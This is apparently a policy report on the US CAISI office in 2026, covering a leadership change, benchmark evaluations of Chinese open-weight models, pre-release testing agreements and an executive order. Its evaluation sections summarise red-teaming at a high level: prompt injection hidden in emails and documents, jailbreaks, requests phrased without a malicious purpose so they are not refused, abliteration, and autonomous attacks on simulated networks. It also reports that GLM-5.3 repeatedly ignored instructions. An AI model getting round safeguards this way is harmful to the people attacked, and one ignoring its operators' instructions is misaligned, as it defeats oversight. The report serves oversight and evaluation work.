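The main argument against the removal is that it would make technical experts less willing to work for the government. Nimitz Tech linked the episode to the government's wider difficulty in recruiting them. Most people who understand frontier models work at the companies that build them. A researcher thinking of leaving one of those companies for the government would now have to consider that the White House might object to their work there after they had resigned.

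The Trump administration had also dismissed technical staff before. TIME reported in 2025 that the Biden administration had recruited more than 200 AI and technology specialists in its last 18 months. Several former officials told TIME that the Trump administration quickly pushed most of them out, even though its agencies were looking for people with the same experience. The former officials considered this an enormous waste and thought agencies might have to pay outside companies for the work.

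Losing applicants would have been a problem for CAISI when the administration was asking Congress to pay for new AI posts. Without staff numbers, it is hard to tell whether the removal put people off. Any effect may have been limited to Anthropic employees, who had the most reason to expect trouble. Researchers at companies on better terms with the White House could have seen the case as part of a dispute that did not involve them.

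Choosing Fall did not solve the recruitment problem. He had managed scientists for years, but he was not an AI researcher whose reputation would attract others to the office.

There was little public debate over Burns compared with the interest in CAISI itself. Neither Mitchell nor MeriTalk quotes an AI researcher, a former official or a member of Congress on his removal. MeriTalk mentions Rep. Jay Obernolte, but only for his campaign to make CAISI permanent. Obernolte's June bill would make the commerce secretary legally responsible for choosing the director, though it would not stop the White House from pressing for someone else.

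## CAISI's model evaluations from May 2026

Between May and September 2026, CAISI published four evaluations, all of Chinese open-weight AI models. Two appeared before the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation and two after. In the same period, CAISI tested American models before their release and examined Anthropic's safeguards.

CAISI began this series before Fall became director. The AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate frontier models from China. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. In November, it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

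| Model | Developer | Evaluation published | Was Fall in office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1 May 2026 | Yes, but CAISI ran the tests in April, the month of his appointment |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 17 July 2026 | Apparently yes; the department confirmed his resignation three days later |
| Kimi K3 (joint test with the UK) | Moonshot AI | 23 July 2026 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 17 September 2026 | No |

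### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro about a week after the Commerce Department chose Fall, so he inherited at least part of the work, including the choice of benchmarks.

There were nine benchmarks in five domains:

- **Cybersecurity:** CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text.
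- **Software engineering:** In SWE-Bench Verified, the model fixes problems that users reported in real software projects. In PortBench, it rewrites a working tool in another programming language.
- **Natural sciences:** GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and FrontierScience includes problems from international science olympiads.
- **Abstract reasoning:** ARC-AGI-2 contains puzzles in which the model must work out a rule from a few examples.
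- **Mathematics:** OTIS-AIME-2025, PUMaC 2024 and SMT 2025 use problems at the level of advanced high school competitions.

Two of the nine benchmarks were not public. CAISI built PortBench itself and kept it private. For ARC-AGI-2, it used a "semi-private" set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which a limited number of outside organizations may have seen. Private tests help because AI companies train their models on text from the internet. If that text includes a benchmark's answers, a model can score well by reproducing them.

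CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on rented cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check its setup for mistakes. For longer tasks, CAISI gave every model the same simple agent software and a fixed budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are OpenAI models, and Opus 4.6 is from Anthropic.

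| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimate) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
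| SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| **Overall rating** | **1260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested. It came close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, by one point on one and by at least two points on the others. It was far behind GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek itself reported results roughly level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

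### How CAISI calculated the overall ratings

CAISI based the ratings on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. When students take different exams, some harder than others, their raw marks are not comparable, but the pattern of right and wrong answers can be used to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treated the AI models as the students and the benchmark tasks as the questions.

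It used the simplest version of the method. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, θ − δ is zero and the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at the task. That chance approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty, and zero as it falls further below.

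The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model's odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI could therefore give each model one rating and compare any two models directly.

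CAISI put the models' abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5's rating of 1260 is 460 points above DeepSeek's 800, so its odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). Of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93%, and Opus 4.6, rated 199 points above DeepSeek, would solve about 75%.

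The factor of 3 is probably rounded. In July CAISI described the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds for every 400 points, which is a factor of about 3.16 for every 200. With that factor, GPT-5.5's odds would be about 14 times DeepSeek's, but GPT-5.5 would still solve about 93% of the tasks.

CAISI gave 95% confidence intervals for the ratings. The intervals were ±28 points for both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, far too small to account for the gap between the two models' ratings. GPT-5.4 mini's interval was ±46 points and overlapped with DeepSeek's, so it is unclear which of those two models was better.

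To estimate the abilities, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. It gave the five domains equal weight, and did the same for the benchmarks within each domain. It then plotted each model's ability against its release date and drew separate trend lines for the leading American and leading Chinese models. The American line was roughly eight months ahead.

This method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every domain. DeepSeek's results fit that assumption poorly, because it almost matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics and trailed badly elsewhere. But the mathematics tests may have been too easy to show a difference. DeepSeek solved 96% of the 55 problems in PUMaC 2024, so even if GPT-5.5's odds of solving each problem were 12.5 times as high, it would have solved only about two more.

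### Cost

CAISI also compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of an American model of similar ability. It used GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token.

DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of the 7 benchmarks compared, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI counted only tasks that both models had solved. It left out PortBench because its cost method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because GPT-5.4 mini's run had technical problems.

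DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, at $1.74 per million tokens against $0.75. It charged less for output, at $3.48 against $4.50, and about a fifth as much for input it had already processed. That last price matters most when an agent has to reread the same material many times.

In September 2025 CAISI had found the opposite, that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used that evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates". The May evaluation was less favorable to American companies on cost, and CAISI published it without a statement from Lutnick or Fall. Unlike the September evaluation, it did not cover DeepSeek's safeguards or how far the model repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

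### Objections to the DeepSeek evaluation

Outsiders cannot fully check the three results that contributed most to DeepSeek's lag. They cannot run PortBench, and CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of it. They also cannot freely inspect the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In July, CAISI described the third benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, as public, but CAISI had tested DeepSeek on only some of the challenges and used a statistical model to estimate its score of 32%.

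CAISI said it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. If so, it did not choose them after seeing the results to make DeepSeek look worse, which would be the most serious suspicion. But committing in advance does not show that the set was a fair sample of what people use AI for. A set with more mathematics and less cybersecurity would have produced a smaller gap.

One of CAISI's charts compares DeepSeek's model with American models on two groups of benchmarks. The model roughly equals the American ones on the first group, which DeepSeek chose, and falls behind on the second, which comes from CAISI's set. The second group leaves out the CAISI benchmarks on which DeepSeek did well, so the full table of scores is a better guide.

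The private test scores do not support the conclusion that DeepSeek trained its model to do well on public tests. The model fell from 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on the private PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini fell by almost the same amount, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may just be harder for weaker models. If memorized answers raised the public scores, they may have helped GPT-5.4 mini just as much.

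The cost comparison is weaker than the capability comparison because it uses only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI's rule for choosing that model could also have excluded good competitors, since a model with a high price per token can still be cheap to use if it solves tasks with fewer tokens. The result supports the claim that DeepSeek was usually cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, but not that it was cheaper than American models in general.

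Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured a smaller gap than CAISI did. It reported in late May that since January the best open-weight models had been on average four months behind the best closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters. Epoch used its own combination of benchmarks and compared open and closed models from any country, so its figure does not directly contradict CAISI's. Still, the difference is large enough that CAISI's eight-month figure is best read as the gap on its particular tests.

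### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI (2026), the office finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. This was the only one of the four evaluations that CAISI both carried out and published while Fall was director. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated 8 July on its cover but gives Z.ai's stock market value as of 17 July, so staff were still updating it on the day of publication.

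CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was broader than its assessment of DeepSeek. CAISI tested the model's general abilities, ability to carry out cyberattacks, resistance to hijacking and safeguards.

CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a gap of about six months. In cybersecurity, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6, which was only four months old at the time.

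CAISI used CTF-Archive-Diamond again and added ExploitBench, a public test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench uses 41 real security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing V8 to running arbitrary code.

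| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

CAISI ran these capability tests on versions of the American models without the extra filters their developers normally place around them. With the filters, the models might have refused some tasks, and CAISI would have underestimated what they could do.

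GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, CAISI's private test, well below the 60% that the older Opus 4.6 had scored in the May evaluation and no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. This result did not support Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt.

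The security results were better for Z.ai. CAISI hid an attacker's instructions in the emails, calendar events and documents of its simulated office. It tried 31 publicly available attacks, and none of the ones it selected for the final test hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used its automated attacker, which GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one type of attack goal and one way of delivering the instructions, so it is limited evidence of the model's overall security.

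CAISI had reported much worse results for DeepSeek in September 2025. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using frontier American models to follow an attacker's instructions. GLM-5.2's results show that not all Chinese models resisted hijacking poorly.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on whether a request stated a malicious purpose. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it 10 ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks without any stated malicious purpose, so an attacker could get help by leaving out the reason for the request.

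The model also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI checked whether the answers were detailed but not whether they were correct, so the test does not show how much the answers would help someone make a biological weapon.

Refusals offer limited protection in any open-weight model. A person who downloads GLM-5.2 can alter its parameters to remove its refusals, a technique called abliteration. CAISI did not test altered versions, so its results show how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone and understate what a determined attacker could do.

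### The joint test of Kimi K3 with the UK

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its parameters by 27 July. The results came out on 23 July, three days after the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation, though some of the work may have started while he was still in office. According to NIST, the two institutes had already tested a model together before its release, prior to Fall's appointment, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute.

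The test covered only cyberattacks. The way the institutes had to access Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the results as preliminary.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report a week earlier had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, so small differences between the two publications mean little. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

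The institutes also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The models started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The two most reliable closed models on public release had completed it in 6 and 7. The institutes concluded from this one success that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself, if someone told it to and gave it initial access. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders, its designers had deliberately left a route through it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

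Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Its overall cyber rating was less certain than the other models' ratings because the institutes calculated it from ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, several weeks after Fall left. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would wait two weeks before releasing the parameters, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It planned to use the time to strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that only verified users would have access to the most sensitive cyber functions, and compared the plan to Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

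CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Irregular, an AI security company, reached a similar conclusion in October. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

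The delay does not seem to have produced strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in showing its own models are safer, but CAISI had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2.

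### The cybersecurity gap in late 2026

UK AISI estimated in July that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier. The model came closer to the frontier on short tests of particular skills than on long attacks against simulated networks. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. In October, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two organizations used different tests, so the higher figure in October does not show that the gap had widened.

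## The May 2026 testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

On 5 May 2026, twelve days after the Commerce Department chose Fall, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024.

Under the agreements, CAISI would evaluate the three companies' models before release and do "targeted research" on their capabilities and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Officials hoped to spot threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before the models were widely used, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI* (2026).

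The announcement came a day after reports that the White House might require government clearance for new models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called it a sharp change for an administration that had wanted to beat China by innovating without guardrails. That describes the White House's attitude better than CAISI's work, since the office had been testing unreleased models since the Biden administration.

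### How testing works under an agreement

Neither CAISI nor the companies have published the agreements. NIST's announcement, together with slides it had shown in March, gives the process in outline:

1. The developer gives CAISI access to a model before releasing it. The developer often supplies a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.
2. CAISI's staff test the model for abilities that matter to national security, such as breaking into computer networks. Specialists from other agencies can take part.
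3. If a test involves secret information, the testers can run it in a classified setting. A question about nuclear weapons, for example, may itself be secret.
4. CAISI reports its findings to the developer, which decides whether to change the model. National security agencies also receive findings.
5. CAISI can continue testing after the model's release.

In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce instructed CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations. Classified testing went beyond those instructions, but the May agreements do not necessarily contradict them, because another agency could lead the classified tests.

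The announcement did not set a minimum time for testing. CAISI can run automated benchmarks quickly, but outside specialists need longer to try a model on realistic tasks and study its answers. A company could therefore give CAISI early access as promised but leave too little time for a thorough evaluation.

### The TRAINS Taskforce's part in testing

The specialists from other agencies work with CAISI mainly through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the office set up in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce to Collaborate on*, the taskforce's members develop tests, jointly assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. Their work covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

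CAISI could not cover all of these subjects with its own small staff. The taskforce's first members included the Pentagon's AI office, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The laboratories included Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which Fall's former office at the Energy Department oversees. PNNL (2024) described the taskforce as a chance for AI safety experts to evaluate models before deployment.

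By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce, according to NIST. It added this figure to its description of the taskforce the day before the announcement but did not name the newer members.

### What changed from the 2024 agreements

CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). Neither the spokesperson nor NIST said which terms had changed.

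The announcement says the agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", a subject Lutnick added to CAISI's work in 2025. It also mentions classified testing, and says CAISI and the companies wrote the agreements to be flexible enough for rapid advances in AI. NIST's announcement of the 2024 agreements focused on measuring and reducing the models' risks. The 2026 terms therefore probably put more weight on national security and foreign rivals, but only the agreements' texts could confirm this.

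It is also unclear what happens if a developer disputes a finding or refuses to hand over a particular model. No law required the companies to take part, so a developer could probably refuse without legal penalty.

CAISI had published few of its results for American models. Companies would share less if CAISI told their competitors or potential attackers about unfixed weaknesses. But keeping results confidential means that outsiders cannot judge how good the tests are.

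In June, shortly after President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Sen. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open results help other researchers and warn American businesses about insecure Chinese models (Budd, 2026). CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the instruction either did not cover Chinese models or did not last.

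### The figure of more than 40 evaluations

NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Nearly all of this work must have come before Fall's selection. CAISI began evaluating models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI will allow the US government to review their*. Forty evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026 would be about two a month. At that rate, CAISI would have completed only about one between Fall's selection and the announcement.

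NIST's total of "more than 40 such evaluations" does not show how many models CAISI tested before release. NIST gave the figure after mentioning evaluations before release, assessments after release and other research, and did not break it down by type. It also did not say how many models the evaluations covered or how long they took, so a quick check and a month of expert testing might each count as one.

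### What the companies said

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* is the most detailed company statement. Microsoft said it would work with CAISI on "adversarial assessments", which look for unexpected behavior, ways to misuse a model and ways it can fail. It compared them to testing a car's airbags and brakes. The two sides would develop shared datasets and procedures so that others could repeat the tests. The work would also use Microsoft's own tools for detecting tampered models.

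Microsoft tests its own models, but said that governments have national security expertise that companies lack. It signed an agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute at the same time as its agreement with CAISI. The British agreement includes research on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations, which Microsoft did not mention when describing its work with CAISI.

Microsoft promised to apply what it learned to the design and release of its products, but did not commit to delaying a model if CAISI found a serious problem.

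Google DeepMind and xAI seem to have published nothing comparable. OpenAI, which already had an agreement, called in early June for the government to strengthen CAISI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. KEYT reported that much of the industry wanted CAISI as its main government contact because of CAISI's technical knowledge and existing agreements. The companies also had an interest in supporting CAISI because it could not regulate them, unlike some of the alternatives under discussion.

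### The announcement disappears

The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within a week. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that on 11 May the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website. The department and the White House did not respond to her questions. The three companies did not respond to Reuters either, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

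The most likely explanation is a dispute over which part of the government should test AI models. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in The Washington Post (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*) that Commerce officials were fighting national security aides, in what one person called a "knife fight", over a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role.

MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), a repost summarizing the Post's story, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had proposed a large testing center under the director of national intelligence. Commerce officials opposed it, and some argued that CAISI already had the experts and a sound method. The repost says CAISI took the announcement down on Friday 8 May because of feeling within the White House.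 It does not specify who objected or why, or whether Fall had any say in the decision.

Officials were also contradicting one another in public, and an announcement about government testing was awkward while the administration's policy was unsettled. That same week Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested testing new models much as the Food and Drug Administration tests drugs, and releasing them only once "proven safe". Within hours, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles wrote that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

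CAISI was still testing frontier models after the announcement was removed, two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July. In August Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Lutnick to justify the removal. Khanna (2026) presented the removal as one of several signs of instability at CAISI.

### Was voluntary access enough?

The agreements' clearest achievement was bringing in more companies. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part. This is true of the five companies usually considered the leaders, but that group did not include Meta.

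Wider participation matters because a company that submits its models for testing risks losing time to competitors that do not. Wider participation also lets CAISI compare different companies' models before release. CAISI still could not delay a model's release, however badly the model performed.

In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law doubted that the president could make testing compulsory. They considered which laws might allow it and took the Defense Production Act of 1950 most seriously. The act lets the president direct private companies to help meet defense needs, and President Biden had used it to require testing of AI models. But its power to collect information is mainly for finding weak points in defense supply chains, and Ball and Frazier thought it was a poor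 fit for forcing a company to hand over a model.

Ball and Frazier proposed that companies voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with any model that had important new abilities. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, it would warn CISA. CISA could then use an existing emergency fund to help local governments and businesses improve their defenses, but by law its director would first have to decide that a significant incident was likely to happen imminently. Ball and Frazier thought the wide release of a model able to carry out a 20-hour network attack would probably qualify.

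In their view, companies would agree in order to avoid blame. For example, if a company released a powerful hacking model days before the November elections, politicians might claim that someone had used it to tamper with the results. Companies would also want to show that compulsory testing was unnecessary.

This argument explains well why companies would join, but it is weaker on why they would wait, because a company that expects a competitor to release first has a strong reason to cut the testing short. Ball and Frazier also did not consider export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. The government could therefore restrict a model, though not through CAISI's agreements.

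The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, preferred voluntary testing even if the government could impose something stronger. It warned that officials with the power to approve models might start by requiring safeguards against cyberweapons and later demand that models agree with federal policy. Voluntary testing avoids this danger because a company can refuse, but that also means it offers little protection against a reckless company.

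Some people in the intelligence agencies wanted compulsory testing, according to MEXC's account of the Post's story. Other federal officials worried that early access to models would attract foreign spies, according to The Next Web. Models without safeguards would be especially useful to spies. The risk depends partly on whether companies give CAISI copies of their models or let it use the models on their own computers. The announcement does not specify which they will do.

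It is hard to tell how much the testing improved the models. NIST said the agreements were "driving voluntary product improvements" but gave no examples. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have reported others privately, but the British institute also works with the companies in confidence, so confidentiality alone does not explain the difference. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI should be able to do the same kind of work, since the leading companies are American.

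### Did Fall negotiate the agreements?

Fall most likely announced agreements that others had largely negotiated. Twelve days would have been very little time to settle terms with three large companies, including rules for classified testing. CAISI had been under instructions since June 2025 to make such agreements, and it could use those with OpenAI and Anthropic as templates. Microsoft's simultaneous agreement with the British institute also suggests longer planning.

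NIST's slides from March also suggest that CAISI could have signed one of the May agreements before Fall arrived. They mention three unnamed frontier developers that already had memorandums with CAISI. Two were almost certainly OpenAI and Anthropic, and the third may have been one of the companies in the May announcement.

Fall could still have approved the final wording or decided when to announce the agreements. He may also have known about the talks earlier, as an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary. There is no public account of who led the negotiations or signed for CAISI.

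### Fall's public record as director

In a two-sentence statement on the agreements, Fall called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI and what it means for national security. He said the agreements would help CAISI expand its work "in the public interest at a critical moment". He did not say whether testing should be compulsory or what CAISI should do if a company ignored its findings.

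This seems to be his only substantial public statement as director. He appears to have given no speech, interview or testimony to Congress between May and July, although he had testified several times in his earlier jobs and Congress was considering a bill about CAISI. It was Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, who told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources.

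Fall took part in private meetings. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on 18 June that he was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit. According to Transformer, Fall met Anthropic and administration officials during the dispute over the company's models. Neither account describes what he said.

Others also seem to have seen Fall as a minor figure in decisions about CAISI. When Budd objected to the reported ban on publishing CAISI's findings, he wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and copied five other officials, including Lutnick but not Fall.

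## June and July 2026: the executive order, the Anthropic export controls and CAISI's part in them

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, almost six weeks after the Commerce Department chose Fall. It called for a system for the government to examine powerful AI models before release, which CAISI had been doing since 2024. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention CAISI.

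### What the order asked of AI companies

The order is mainly about cybersecurity. One part tells agencies to strengthen the defenses of government computer systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models. Another part calls for a voluntary framework, due within 60 days, under which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities pass a certain threshold;
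- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, which would use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. News reports, including Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), often described it as a period before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer much less. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

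The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models.

### Who was to test the models

The order gave the main duties to the Treasury and to two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA.

| Task | Who is responsible | Commerce Department's role |
|---|---|---|
| Create classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a threshold for coverage | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Adviser, through NIST's director |
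| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Adviser, through NIST's director |
| Make the final "determination" on coverage | NSA's director | None specified |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | None specified |

CAISI was therefore formally involved in this work through Arvind Raman, whom the Senate had confirmed as NIST's director two weeks earlier. Fall had no role of his own under the order.

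The order is unclear about what the NSA director decides. It says the director makes "such a determination", directly after a sentence about setting the threshold, designating models and sharing the results with developers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) took this to mean deciding which models the framework covers. Sen. Ted Budd, in his letter about CAISI's publications, took it to mean deciding when to share results. On either reading, the order requires the director to consult several officials, none of them from the Commerce Department.

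CAISI could still help, because the order required the lead agencies to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) suggests that the new assessments might build on CAISI's existing ones. The order covered only cyber capabilities, so it did not reassign CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order provided no new money and left unclear which organizations should do technical work such as developing the tests. It also warned that the framework could miss important models if major developers stayed out or the review period was too short. CAISI's voluntary agreements had the same weaknesses.

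On 5 June, Trump signed a related memorandum on the use of AI for national security. It directed the departments of War and Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI, work that could include joint testing. The Congressional Research Service does not list the Commerce Department among the agencies given this task.

CAISI took part in discussions while officials were preparing the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists CAISI among the offices the company had worked with over the previous ten weeks as the government developed its approach. But officials also kept CAISI's own testing out of public view during that time. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take down its May announcement because the White House was still working out the order. This supports the view that the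 announcement was removed because of the dispute over who should test models.

### The pause in publishing

On 9 June, a week after the executive order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. According to Gizmodo's summary, the instruction was a pause while the government carried out the order, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials behind it. The Journal linked the instruction to concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

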